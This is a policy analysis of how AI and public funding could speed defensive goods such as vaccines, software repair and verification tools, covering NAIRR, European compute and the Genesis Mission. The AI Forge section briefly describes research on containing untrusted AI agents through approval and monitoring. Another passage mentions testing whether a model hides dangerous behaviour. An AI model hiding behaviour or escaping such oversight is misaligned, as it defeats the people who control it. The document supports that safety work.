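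The plan also saves time by letting regulators authorise a vaccine before there is direct evidence that it prevents disease. In CEPI's *The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit*, the Oxford vaccine researcher Sarah Gilbert says a 100-day goal leaves no time for large final trials like those developers ran in 2020. AI can't decide for regulators whether the time saved justifies authorising a vaccine with less evidence.

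The 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola tested this timetable. Oxford's vaccine carries its genetic instructions in the same harmless virus, or viral vector, as the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. One of the developers said the vaccine went from concept to clinic in eight weeks, according to Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*. The Serum Institute of India made 620,000 doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Reuters' *Oxford begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* reported that Oxford then launched a safety trial in 50 healthy adults on 13 July.

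The next step was much slower. CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) shows that on 13 October the trial testing whether vaccines prevent the disease was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval. It began later that month with an existing vaccine for a related virus. Participants first received the Oxford vaccine on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Confirmed cases had passed 2,500 when the first volunteer in the safety trial was vaccinated. By 30 November they had passed 12,100, and nearly 6,000 people had died.

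If AI had eliminated the eight weeks of design and preparation, and every later step had taken just as long, the Oxford vaccine would have been ready for the efficacy trial in early October, before the trial had permission to start. More candidates wouldn't have helped much either. allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026) reports that doses of a second candidate, from Moderna, were already in the country and waiting to enter the trial. Setting up trial networks with agreed protocols before an outbreak, as CEPI recommended in 2022, might have saved more time than faster design.

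CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) cites modelling in which COVID-19 vaccines within 100 days would have prevented more than 8.3 million deaths. It attributes slow progress to fragmented financing, uneven regulatory preparation and poor coordination between emergencies. According to GloPID-R, a network of organisations that fund epidemic research, the mission's latest progress report found the 100-day target still out of reach in many areas. A funder could use AI to prepare prototype vaccines for many virus families between outbreaks, but would also have to pay for trials, and their cost affects how large a purchase commitment has to be.

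### Software

For software, AI is best suited to finding flaws and drafting fixes. A working attack quickly confirms that a flaw is real, and automated tests can show whether a fix breaks other functions. After that, a person who understands the code usually has to decide whether to accept the change, and every user has to install it.

The speed-up formula describes a single repair that never waits in a queue. When repairs arrive continuously, the slowest step limits how many are finished. Suppose a project's maintainers can review ten reports a month and normally receive ten. If AI tools raise the number received to 30, the maintainers still review only ten. After a year, 240 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait two years unless somebody moves it up the queue.

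*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem inside a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. The study followed 802 developers and about 196,000 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

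Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output 1.46-fold, though some of their other methods give smaller gains. Total changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

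The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence that automated review can take over part of the work. It is weaker evidence about security, because a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem.

Open-source projects may gain less than the company, which put no limit on spending for AI coding tools and paid its reviewers. Adopting AI increased developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the code that most needs repair is in projects like PHP, libxml2 and OpenSSL, which all date from long before 2022.

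AI may soon make it cheap to rewrite old code in power grids or government systems, but IFP expects slow government procurement to delay installation of the new versions.

### Verification tools

AI verification needs software, hardware, and rival governments' trust in the result. No AI verification tool is publicly known to have gone from design to use between rival states, so there are no observed durations to put into the formula.

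AI could do much of the design work, such as comparing ways for a chip to report what it is running without revealing a company's models. Prototyping the hardware is slower, because when engineers find a mistake in a chip, a factory has to make a new one and the engineers have to test it again. This is one reason to build the shared hardware testbeds that IFP recommends.

AI can also speed up some of the attack testing. Agents can search the tool's software for weaknesses day and night, but testing its defences against an owner with a laboratory requires somebody to open the device and physically tamper with it. Even if a hundred attacks fail, the next one might work. No test result can prove the design secure, so a funder can't leave agents to improve it until it passes.

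Adoption may well take longest, because a government has little reason to trust a tool that its rival's AI designed unless its own engineers can inspect it. Inspection could take longer if automation produces a more complicated design.

In a hypothetical schedule, the design takes 6 months, prototypes take 12, attack testing takes 6 and adoption takes 36, for a total of 60 months. If AI does all of the design and half of the attack testing ten times faster, the total falls to about 52 months. If the two governments instead begin adoption talks as soon as the design is ready, while engineers build and test the prototypes, the total falls to 42 months without any help from AI. This second plan works only if governments will negotiate over unfinished hardware. IFP wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

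### Could AI shorten the later steps too?

All these calculations assume that AI does not speed up the slow steps. An optimist can reasonably object that better candidates would fail less often and that simulations could replace some of the testing.

Suppose a vaccine trial takes two years and each candidate has a one in five chance of success. A developer that tests one candidate at a time will need five trials on average, or ten years. If AI finds candidates with a two in five chance, the average falls to two and a half trials, or five years. The project takes half as long even though each trial still takes two years. The formula doesn't account for this gain unless the funder also changes the time it allows for trials.

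In Citeline's *How AI Can Help Reduce Vaccine R&D*, Melanie Saville, then head of research and development at CEPI, predicted that AI would help with everything from choosing which part of a virus to target to automating clinical trials. The best test of her forecast would be to compare how often vaccine candidates chosen with and without AI succeed in late trials. That comparison would take years because the candidates have to go through the trials first.

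There is already good evidence that AI can speed up paperwork. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) found that an AI tool cut the time needed to draft applications to start human trials by about 97%, though experts still had to check and finish the drafts. Even a saving that large would shorten the whole project by only about 5% if drafting took 5% of the total time.

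Simulation could save more time, but the evidence for it is weaker. In its 2022 plan, CEPI hoped that computer models would help identify which immune responses show that a vaccine protects people, and help assess whether it might be toxic. It also called for immune markers that would give an answer sooner than the usual 14 to 21 days. But CEPI listed the use of simulations in regulators' decisions among the harder problems. A regulator would want evidence that a model had correctly predicted the results of real trials before relying on the model in place of a trial. A funder who wants simulation to shorten future trials could therefore pay for current trials to take immune measurements more often and share the data, which developers will need to build and check the models.

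## What can national research computers be directed to do?

Simulating immune responses takes time on AI chips, and universities have few such chips. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* quotes a Stanford report finding that academics with any AI chips typically have between one and eight, while industry researchers may have thousands. Time on a national research computer is usually free of charge. More people want time than the machines can serve, so a government that sets the rules for choosing between them can favour defensive work.

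### How researchers get time

NAIRR, the US programme, is a single place to apply for time on many machines, mostly at universities and national laboratories, and for credits that companies donate. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Researchers can submit a request of up to three pages at any time of year. At least two reviewers read each request, in rounds held about once a month. A committee then matches the successful requests to particular machines and may change the amount. Applicants hear within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. That is slow for an emergency but much faster than the 20 months that some American researchers wait for a grant. Successful applicants have 12 months to use the time, and must report on their progress and make the results public.

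Computing time is usually awarded in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Cloud services are awarded in dollars or credits, and model access can be awarded in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers expect applicants to show how they calculated the amount they request. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives examples of good and bad requests. In a good one, a team had found that one training run of its model took about 500 chip-hours on one type of chip. It planned 200 runs, half of them on that type, so it asked for 100 × 500 = 50,000 chip-hours. In a weaker one, the team asked for 18,000 hours on machines with four chips each, or 72,000 chip-hours. It mentioned earlier experiments that had used between 500 and 2,000 chip-hours, but never showed how these added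 up to 72,000.

Another team wanted OpenAI's GPT-4o model to answer questions from visitors to a public data website. It expected to use 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $250 + $1,125 = $1,375 a month. (The slides, which tell applicants to show their maths, say $1,335.)

### Where a government can steer

| Decision | How it could favour defensive work | What happens now |
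|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Invite software maintainers and public health laboratories as well as universities | NAIRR requires a US-based organisation and some use of AI; companies may qualify |
| What the call asks for | Name a threat or a missing tool | NAIRR lists six broad focus areas and considers other topics second |
| How reviewers score | Ask who will use the result, and whether they have agreed to | NAIRR reviewers look at fit with the focus areas, readiness, feasibility, need, experience and the estimate of resources |
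| Whether to reserve a share | Set aside chip-hours that only defensive projects can use | Europe's new contracts reserve time for public buyers, whatever the subject |
| What winners must publish | Let teams delay details that would help an attacker | NAIRR requires open results |

The NAIRR Pilot's first call was for projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as testing AI systems or making them harder to attack, and fit with this theme was the first criterion listed. Descriptions of the first projects were available from 6 May 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. Eight days later, the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) was advertising a much broader call, with topics ranging from scientific discovery to sensor data.

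By January 2026, only one of the six focus areas included security, and that area also covered AI methods for scientific discovery. A government can also drop subjects by revising its list of focus areas. A list on the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page includes earth, environmental and climate challenges, but the updated list that Michael and Middelkoop presented in September 2025 doesn't. ACCESS, the US scheme for sharing general research computers, has no theme and takes work from any field.

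For software, a call's review criteria probably matter more than its theme. Before awarding computing time to search for flaws, reviewers could ask for a letter from the software's maintainers saying that they want the reports and can handle them, so that the award doesn't just add to their backlog. The letter would also make it harder for applicants to describe ordinary work as defensive to fit the call.

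The rule on open results suits most public goods, since a repair has to be shared to be useful. But a team that finds a serious flaw shouldn't publish it before there is a patch. The first NAIRR call expected projects to finish within six months, and the usual private disclosure period of up to 90 days could take half of that. Letting teams withhold the details until the patch is out would solve most of this problem. No patch would make a list of dangerous virus mutations harmless, though, so a public machine with an open-results rule is a poor place for that work.

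Companies that contribute to NAIRR sit on the committee that matches requests to machines. A researcher planning to test whether a company's model hides dangerous behaviour may not want that company to see the plan. Applicants who request only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR not to show their requests to the other partners.

### What NAIRR's new money buys

Congress mandated a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) reports that the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The task force did not get that money. Instead, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, launched a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners. The pilot relied heavily on machines the government already funded. *Now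 More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) notes that Congress had still not fully authorised or funded NAIRR in June 2025.

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. It has continued, and by September it had supported over 800 research projects, by NSF's count. That month NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

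The award comes to $7 million a year, compared with the $433 million a year that the task force wanted. The two sums pay for different things, though. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids to run the centre, says that the money can't pay for:

- research projects by the centre itself
- buying or running the machines that researchers use for their projects
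- competitions to select and fund new resources for NAIRR

It can pay for a website where people apply, for user support and training, and for staff who coordinate the organisations that supply chips, data and models. This work is useful but adds no computing capacity, so if the government wants more chips for defensive research, it will have to take them from other users or pay for them separately.

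The centre may still affect who gets the existing chips. It must update its plan for measuring results within six months and give NSF a plan for running allocations and user support within a year. NSF suggests measures such as the number and geographic spread of users and, later, discoveries, patents, start-ups and papers at leading AI conferences. None of these shows whether users installed a patch or whether a vaccine arrived sooner. If NSF judges the centre mainly on them, the centre's staff will have little reason to favour a project whose only result is a repaired software library. NSF will review the centre and agree further milestones after two years, and could then add a measure of whether projects had these practical effects.

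Only Congress can give NAIRR permanent status. The CREATE AI Act would write NAIRR into law and increase its funding. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) were still urging Congress to pass it in May 2026. MeriTalk reported in September that a bipartisan group of senators had earlier that year reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR, but that the programme still had no permanent status. Without a law, a later administration could more easily end NAIRR or change its priorities. NSF has cancelled AI work before. According to Government Executive, the grants it terminated from April 2025 included some on detecting deepfakes.

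NSF's announcement doesn't break the 800 projects down by subject, so it doesn't show how many concerned security, health or AI safety. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe one example, a University of Louisiana at Lafayette team that used NAIRR to study security problems caused by AI coding assistants. But a few examples can't show whether defensive work is 5% of the total or 50%. NAIRR publishes the title and abstract of every project, so someone could sort all 800 in a few weeks, or much faster with an AI model doing the first pass. NSF should have a count by subject before it decides how much more steering NAIRR needs.

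### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain has gone further in letting officials choose how its research computers are used. Its AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, the main machine, with 5,448 recent Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge. When the government announced its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, it promised the institute priority access to these machines. Priority access works much like a reserved share for defensive research, except that the institute is part of the government and doesn't have to compete for time.

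Matt Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the government published in January 2025, recommended expanding the resource at least twentyfold by 2030 and appointing programme directors who could give large amounts of computing time to projects of national importance. A director could, for example, give one vaccine team a thousand chips for a month, which a committee trying to satisfy hundreds of applicants would find difficult. But if the director chooses badly, that computing time is wasted, and there may be no reviewers to object beforehand.

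### Europe buys time in advance

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). It has procured 12 and oversees 19 AI Factories, centres that help start-ups and smaller companies use AI. In July 2026, it invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

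Companies will build and own most of this computing capacity. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) describes the public role as that of an "anchor customer" that agrees to buy computing time before the data centre exists. Payments start only when the centre is ready to operate, and continue for five years. The advance agreement makes it easier for the companies to borrow for construction, much as a purchase commitment helps a vaccine developer.

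| | Four medium sites (each) | Three large sites (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum chips, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Chip counts are in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution. News reports mostly give the phase 2 figures of 75,000 and 100,000 chips, but phase 2 depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that only about €1 billion of the EU's money is firm, and that most of the €30 billion headline total is private investment.

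The new sites also won't be ready for researchers who need chips in 2027. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the large sites to 3 December 2026, and the one for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments needed longer to approve their share. The winners then have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to start operating.

Governments can decide how to use their own computing time. France has committed €100 million to buy capacity for public administration, research and hospitals, according to an AFP report in Income Magazine. The tender's main aims are competitiveness and independence from foreign suppliers, and its only defensive purpose is to keep Europe's own data and infrastructure secure. It allows sensitive work such as simulating attacks on critical infrastructure if the operator adds extra security, but it doesn't require anyone to buy time for that work. If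 a government needs a very large block of chips at once, the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide one, so a government that wanted the capacity during an epidemic would need a stronger clause.

### Awarding compute by contest

Europe has also given out computing time as a prize. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which offered one winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. The winner has to train an open model with at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* adds that a company under EU control had to lead each bid and that applicants needed experience with models of over 100 billion parameters.

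The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) reported in June that a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn had won the contest. Its model will cover all 24 official EU languages. In an earlier contest, four winners chosen from 94 proposals shared 8.8 million computing hours and €1 million, according to The Next Web (2024).

These contests are push funding, because the winner gets computing time for a promising plan and can use all of it even if the project fails. Their advantage over an ordinary call is that the organiser can concentrate a lot of computing time on one precisely described product. The Commission could run the same contest for an open model that drafts and tests software patches, or one that detects new pathogens in sequencing data. It would need to change the eligibility rules, because the groups that know most about wastewater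 sequencing have probably never trained a model with 100 billion parameters.

The amount may also be too small for the stated goal of beating the best existing systems. The largest EuroHPC machine, JUPITER, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, and 2.5% of that is 600 chips. Adding the same share of the other machines would raise the number, but it would have to rise more than a hundredfold to reach the 75,000 chips the EU regards as the minimum for a gigafactory. But 600 chips for a year could be plenty for a specialised defensive model.

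### How public capacity compares with company capacity

NAIRR's machines include five groups of H100-class chips. From the numbers that Dahan and colleagues list, the total is

456 + 136 + 80 + 608 + 80 = 1,360

NAIRR also has older chips, but it shares some of these 1,360 newer chips with other programmes. Isambard-AI alone has four times as many newer chips, and JUPITER has nearly 18 times as many.

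NAIRR has supported 800 projects in a little over two and a half years, or roughly 300 a year. If each ran for a year and took an equal share of NAIRR's 1,360 chips, it would have about 4.5. That is within the range of one to eight that academics typically had anyway, although a project that needs many chips for a week can get them from NAIRR and couldn't from its university's own hardware.

For Europe, the useful number is how many chips the public money will buy time on. The firm EU money and the minimum match from member states come to about €2 billion over five years. Suppose an hour on one H100 costs €2, including support. Five years contain 43,800 hours, so the money buys

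€2,000,000,000 / (€2 × 43,800) ≈ 22,800 chips

running continuously. That is about a tenth of the 220,000 chips that the seven sites must have between them in phase 1, and roughly equal to a second JUPITER. At €4 an hour it would be half as much. Even so, if governments reserved a tenth of 22,800 chips for defensive research, they would have about 2,280, more than all of NAIRR's H100-class chips together.

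Public funding for AI research and computing is far smaller than private investment. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 financial year, and private investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024, which is 33 times as much. According to *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest academic computing commitment in US history is a $457 million facility in Texas that will run for ten years. Private investors put about that much into AI every day and a half in 2024, and they have increased their spending a great deal since.

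Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a much larger ratio from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank: $23,000 of private AI investment for every dollar allocated to NAIRR. This probably overstates the gap, because agencies and companies provide many of NAIRR's resources in kind. Most private investment also goes into commercial products, so it doesn't measure how much defensive research companies do. A closer comparison is with the $1 billion in credits that OpenAI is offering through Daybreak over about six months. That is 29 times the operations centre's five-year budget, though the credits may be worth less than their list price.

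Public computers therefore can't match companies on volume. They can be used for work that companies have no reason to choose, or shouldn't be the ones to choose, such as independent tests of their own models.

### Does steering conflict with broad access?

NAIRR's founders wanted to help researchers whose universities can't afford AI chips. Dahan and colleagues describe its aim as equitable access regardless of an organisation's size or an applicant's field. If reviewers favour vaccines and software security, a linguist at a small college loses out, and NAIRR may miss useful ideas that nobody thought to include in a call for proposals. NAIRR also now has users in all 50 states, which presumably helps its case in Congress, and a programme for twenty security laboratories would have fewer political supporters.

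An hour of computing time can't go to two projects, but reserving a modest share for defensive work would take little from other projects. Suppose NAIRR set aside 20% of its 1,360 H100-class chips, or 272, for 20 defensive projects. Each would get 13.6 chips, three times the 4.5 it would get if all 300 projects shared equally. The other 280 projects would get 3.9 chips each, so the linguist would lose about a seventh of her time. The general pool would stay open to defensive ideas that officials hadn't thought of. If too few good defensive projects applied, NAIRR could return the unused hours to the general pool each month.

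Automation makes the choice harder, because AI tools can write a convincing three-page request in minutes. NAIRR lets a researcher have several requests and several active projects at once, and each request needs at least two reviewers, so reviewers could become as overwhelmed as cURL's maintainers. NAIRR does require a named lead and an institutional email address, which should prevent the worst overload. Test results are harder to fake than plans, so NAIRR could also make more use of its start-up awards, which last up to three months on one machine. A team would then have to show results from a small test before asking for 50,000 chip-hours.

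### Are chip-hours any use without the best models?

The best AI models run on their owners' computers, and a university can't install them on a public machine. One objection is therefore that if AI agents do much of the research, public chips will be of little use without a good agent. An award of 50,000 chip-hours would cover 100,000 of the half-hour trials in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But Claude Opus 4.8 agents devised the training methods for those trials, and only Anthropic and its cloud partners can provide that model.

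Automated research often needs both chips and model access. NAIRR partly provides for this, since it lists OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors. But these contributions are donations, which can be interrupted. Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's cloud contributions were all "on pause" by September 2025 and still were in January 2026. A defensive programme that depends on a donated model could stop halfway through if that donation were paused too.

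Governments could buy model access instead. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents $3,000 of model use for each research question. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would cost $3 million, less than half the annual cost of the NAIRR operations centre. Both of their attempts failed, so the figure doesn't show what a successful one would cost. Europe's tender partly provides for this kind of access. Half of the hours that governments buy from the medium sites, and 40% at the large ones, are for ready-to-use services, including access to models already installed at the site. The models can be open or commercial, but the tender doesn't require them to be the strongest available.

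The objection is strongest for finding software flaws, where the best models are much better than older ones and their owners restrict who can use them. Money alone may not buy access to these models, and a government would have to negotiate access for the researchers it funds. The objection is weaker for projects that need to train a small specialised model, such as one that recognises unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater. These projects need data, chips and people who understand the samples, all of which are scarce, and a public computer can supply the chips.

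## Can governments fund or redirect AI research toward named problems?

Time on a public computer covers only part of what a research project needs. A government that wants a particular problem solved can pay for the whole project, including salaries, laboratory work and access to a model. It can publish a list of problems and give grants to teams to work on them, or sign a contract with a frontier company, which already has the chips and the strongest models. It can also give companies a reason to shift capacity they already own to different research. The United States already gives grants of this kind to research teams on a large scale, but contracts and reallocation for defensive research are still mostly proposals.

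### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The White House leads it, and according to NASA more than 15 federal agencies now take part. The Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, built the shared computing platform. The department's under secretary for science, Darío Gil, directs its share of the work. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that his ultimate goal is to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the $1 trillion the country spends on research and development each year.

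The US Department of Energy's first funding for the Genesis Mission was $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, mostly at its own national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In February 2026 the department published a list of 26 challenges, and in March it offered $293 million to teams that would apply AI to them. National laboratories, universities and companies could apply.

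The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals. In July it selected 278, with universities leading 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to design, license and run nuclear power plants faster and more cheaply. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) added 12 larger second-phase awards in October, worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. It put the first-year total at 297 projects, so fewer than 6% of the proposals succeeded.

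Winners get cash and access to software for running AI agents, models from industry partners, and the national laboratories' supercomputers. This partly solves the problem of researchers having chips but no good model to run on them.

Some of the work is automated research in the full sense. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, AI agents plan experiments for recovering valuable minerals from waste, learn from the results and try again. They have recovered rare earth elements from old magnets, and the Department of Energy says the system can cut the search for a good separation method from months or years to days. The task suits agents because each experiment gives a clear and fairly quick measurement. With funding, the same approach could plausibly improve how laboratories extract a pathogen's genetic material from wastewater.

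### How many of the challenges are defensive?

The number of challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* that count as defensive depends on the rule used. The strictest reasonable rule includes a challenge only if its main purpose is to detect, prevent or respond to an attack, accident or epidemic. The table applies that rule and two looser ones to the full description of each challenge.

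| Rule | Challenges it adds | Running total, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection is the main purpose | Responding to nuclear and radiological threats; detecting nuclear proliferation; tracing nuclear material to its source | 3 |
| Protection is a substantial part of the purpose | The electricity grid; cleaning up nuclear waste | 5 |
| The challenge supports the US nuclear arsenal | Weapons materials; old weapons-test data; experiments at nuclear facilities; weapons design and production; safety reviews at weapons plants | 10 |

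The last row is included because supporters of nuclear deterrence would say that the arsenal prevents attacks. This has long been disputed, and someone who doubts deterrence would leave it out and count only five. Tracing nuclear material is also a borderline case, since it protects people mainly through the threat of retaliation against whoever supplied the material. The threat-response challenge is a much clearer public good. Its designers want to cut the time between detecting a radiological event and responding to it from days to hours, and they expect that civilian emergency services and other countries could adapt the system.

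Even the most generous count includes no challenge on vaccines, AI verification or securing widely used software. Biosecurity appears once, in a list of fields that might benefit from better biotechnology. The challenge on detecting proliferation may indirectly help AI verification, because software that finds hidden nuclear sites in satellite images might also help find undeclared data centres.

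The awards follow the same pattern as the challenges, although the number of challenges is a poor guide to how the money is spent. At least nine of the 12 second-phase projects have another main purpose, such as fusion power, particle physics, geothermal energy or rare earths. One of the nine will make a database of RNA structures five times larger, to train models that can help engineer hardier crops and useful microbes. The work might also help designers of mRNA vaccines, though the team isn't funded for that purpose.

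This is not very surprising, because the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear weapons and power plants, while other agencies handle epidemics. Some of those agencies have now joined. *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements* puts the number of challenges at 33 by late 2026. The National Institutes of Health has started a biomedical branch, but in the White House's announcement, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the health officials talked about cancer, chronic disease and rare conditions.

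Adding a defensive challenge would probably be quick, but paying for it would be harder. The department published its original list 80 days after the executive order, and other agencies extended it within six months. A challenge such as "identify an unfamiliar pathogen in wastewater within three days" would fit the existing format.

### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

The White House says federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. The total includes datasets and the use of research facilities as well as grants, so it isn't $5 billion of new money for researchers. Industry partners have committed another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and tokens, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

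Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office for the 2027 financial year. A Senate draft from November capped funding for Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. Gil told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding".

Critics worry about funding for other research. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the $293 million Genesis call but noted that the president's budget also proposed a 55% cut to NSF. The proposal would reduce NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion in 2026 to $4.0 billion in 2027 (Liu 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). That cut is about 16 times the size of the Genesis call.

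By November there were also reports that Gil's own office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed those reports, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

His denial doesn't settle the matter, but the department's accounts could. Suppose its science programmes spent 100 in the year before Genesis, and Genesis then receives 5. If spending on everything else stays at 100, the money is new. If it falls to 95, Genesis has displaced other research. Relabelling is harder to spot. A fusion team might collect a Genesis grant for work it would have done anyway, and the mission would get credit for that work.

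In November the department was still running on a stopgap law that held spending at 2026 levels. While the total is fixed, extra money for Genesis has to come from another programme. Moving money from a less urgent project to pathogen detection could still benefit defence, but moving it from particle physics to fusion would not, even if it were good science policy. For defence, the list of challenges therefore matters at least as much as the size of the budget.

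### Smaller programmes for AI security

AI Forge has a much narrower list. It is a joint programme of NSF, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for applicants from June 2026, covers three areas:

- interpretability, which means working out why a model behaves as it does
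- control, which means keeping a model within the limits its operator sets
- robustness against people who try to make a model fail

The usual argument for public money is that companies have little commercial reason to do this work soon. University teams will get access to frontier-scale computing and models, because results from small, old models may not apply to the models people need to control.

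Two of the research problems bear directly on automated research. One is how to judge scientific results from AI systems whose knowledge exceeds that of the experts checking them. DARPA wants each result to come with evidence that others can audit. The other is how to contain an agent that nobody fully trusts. Checking every action before it happens would be too slow, so the guide suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and monitoring the rest afterwards. A funder that wants agents to work on vaccines or critical software will need solutions to both problems, as will any company that runs many agents.

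Whether the programme counts as a defensive public good depends partly on who gets the results. It exists because the US military is building AI into warfighting, and a method that makes a model more controllable also makes it more dependable as a weapon. A hospital can use the same method to control its own AI agents if the teams publish it, but most of the benefit goes to one country's armed forces if the best results stay secret.

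DARPA plans to update the guide every six months, which is sensible because research questions in this field can go out of date within a year. Eight frontier companies helped choose the current problems at a workshop in January 2026. Their advice is useful because they know where their models fail, but they also have some reason to keep awkward questions off the list.

Britain's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI gave it money, but the AI Security Institute picks the projects. For research that might embarrass a company, this is better than giving companies more say in what gets funded.

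The fund's roughly £27 million is small for work that needs many chips. At £2 per chip per hour, the whole sum would rent about 1,500 chips for a year, slightly more than NAIRR's whole stock of recent chips, and leave nothing for salaries. The fund can therefore do more for theory and small experiments than for training large models. The best test of both programmes will be whether frontier companies adopt methods that came out of them, and whether those companies would have developed similar methods by then on their own.

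### Paying frontier companies directly

A university team with a grant works outside the AI company, so it usually can't study a model before release or see how the company uses it internally. The company's own staff can do both, which is the main argument for paying the company.

IFP proposes that CAISI sign contracts with frontier companies for priority safety and security work. The contracts could subsidise computing for alignment teams, pay for stronger monitoring of models, or help a company install control and verification tools. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies, where they could see major research projects and how the companies manage risk. IFP recommends that CAISI have a staff of 184 and a budget of at least $84 million a year for all of its work.

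That budget wouldn't buy much computing. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, staff would cost $46 million. The remaining $38 million would rent about 2,200 chips for a year at $2 an hour, with nothing left for the rest of CAISI's work. IFP calls its figure a minimum and expects that managing a response to automated AI research would take substantially more. At the current scale, contracts make more sense for particular jobs that companies keep putting off than for large amounts of general safety research.

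Crowding out is a serious risk, because the companies already do safety research and could cut their own spending on it once CAISI starts paying. To guard against this, CAISI could set a baseline equal to the share of research computing that the company devoted to safety last year. If the share was 5%, CAISI would pay only for what goes beyond 5%. A baseline set as a number of chips would work less well, because a company that doubles its stock of chips every year might have gone from 100 to 200 safety chips without any subsidy, and CAISI would pay for the whole increase. The company would have to show CAISI how it divides its chips between kinds of research. Companies rarely disclose this, so the contract should make the figures a condition of payment. CAISI would also need a strict definition of safety research, so that the company could not charge it for work that mainly makes the model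 more pleasant to use.

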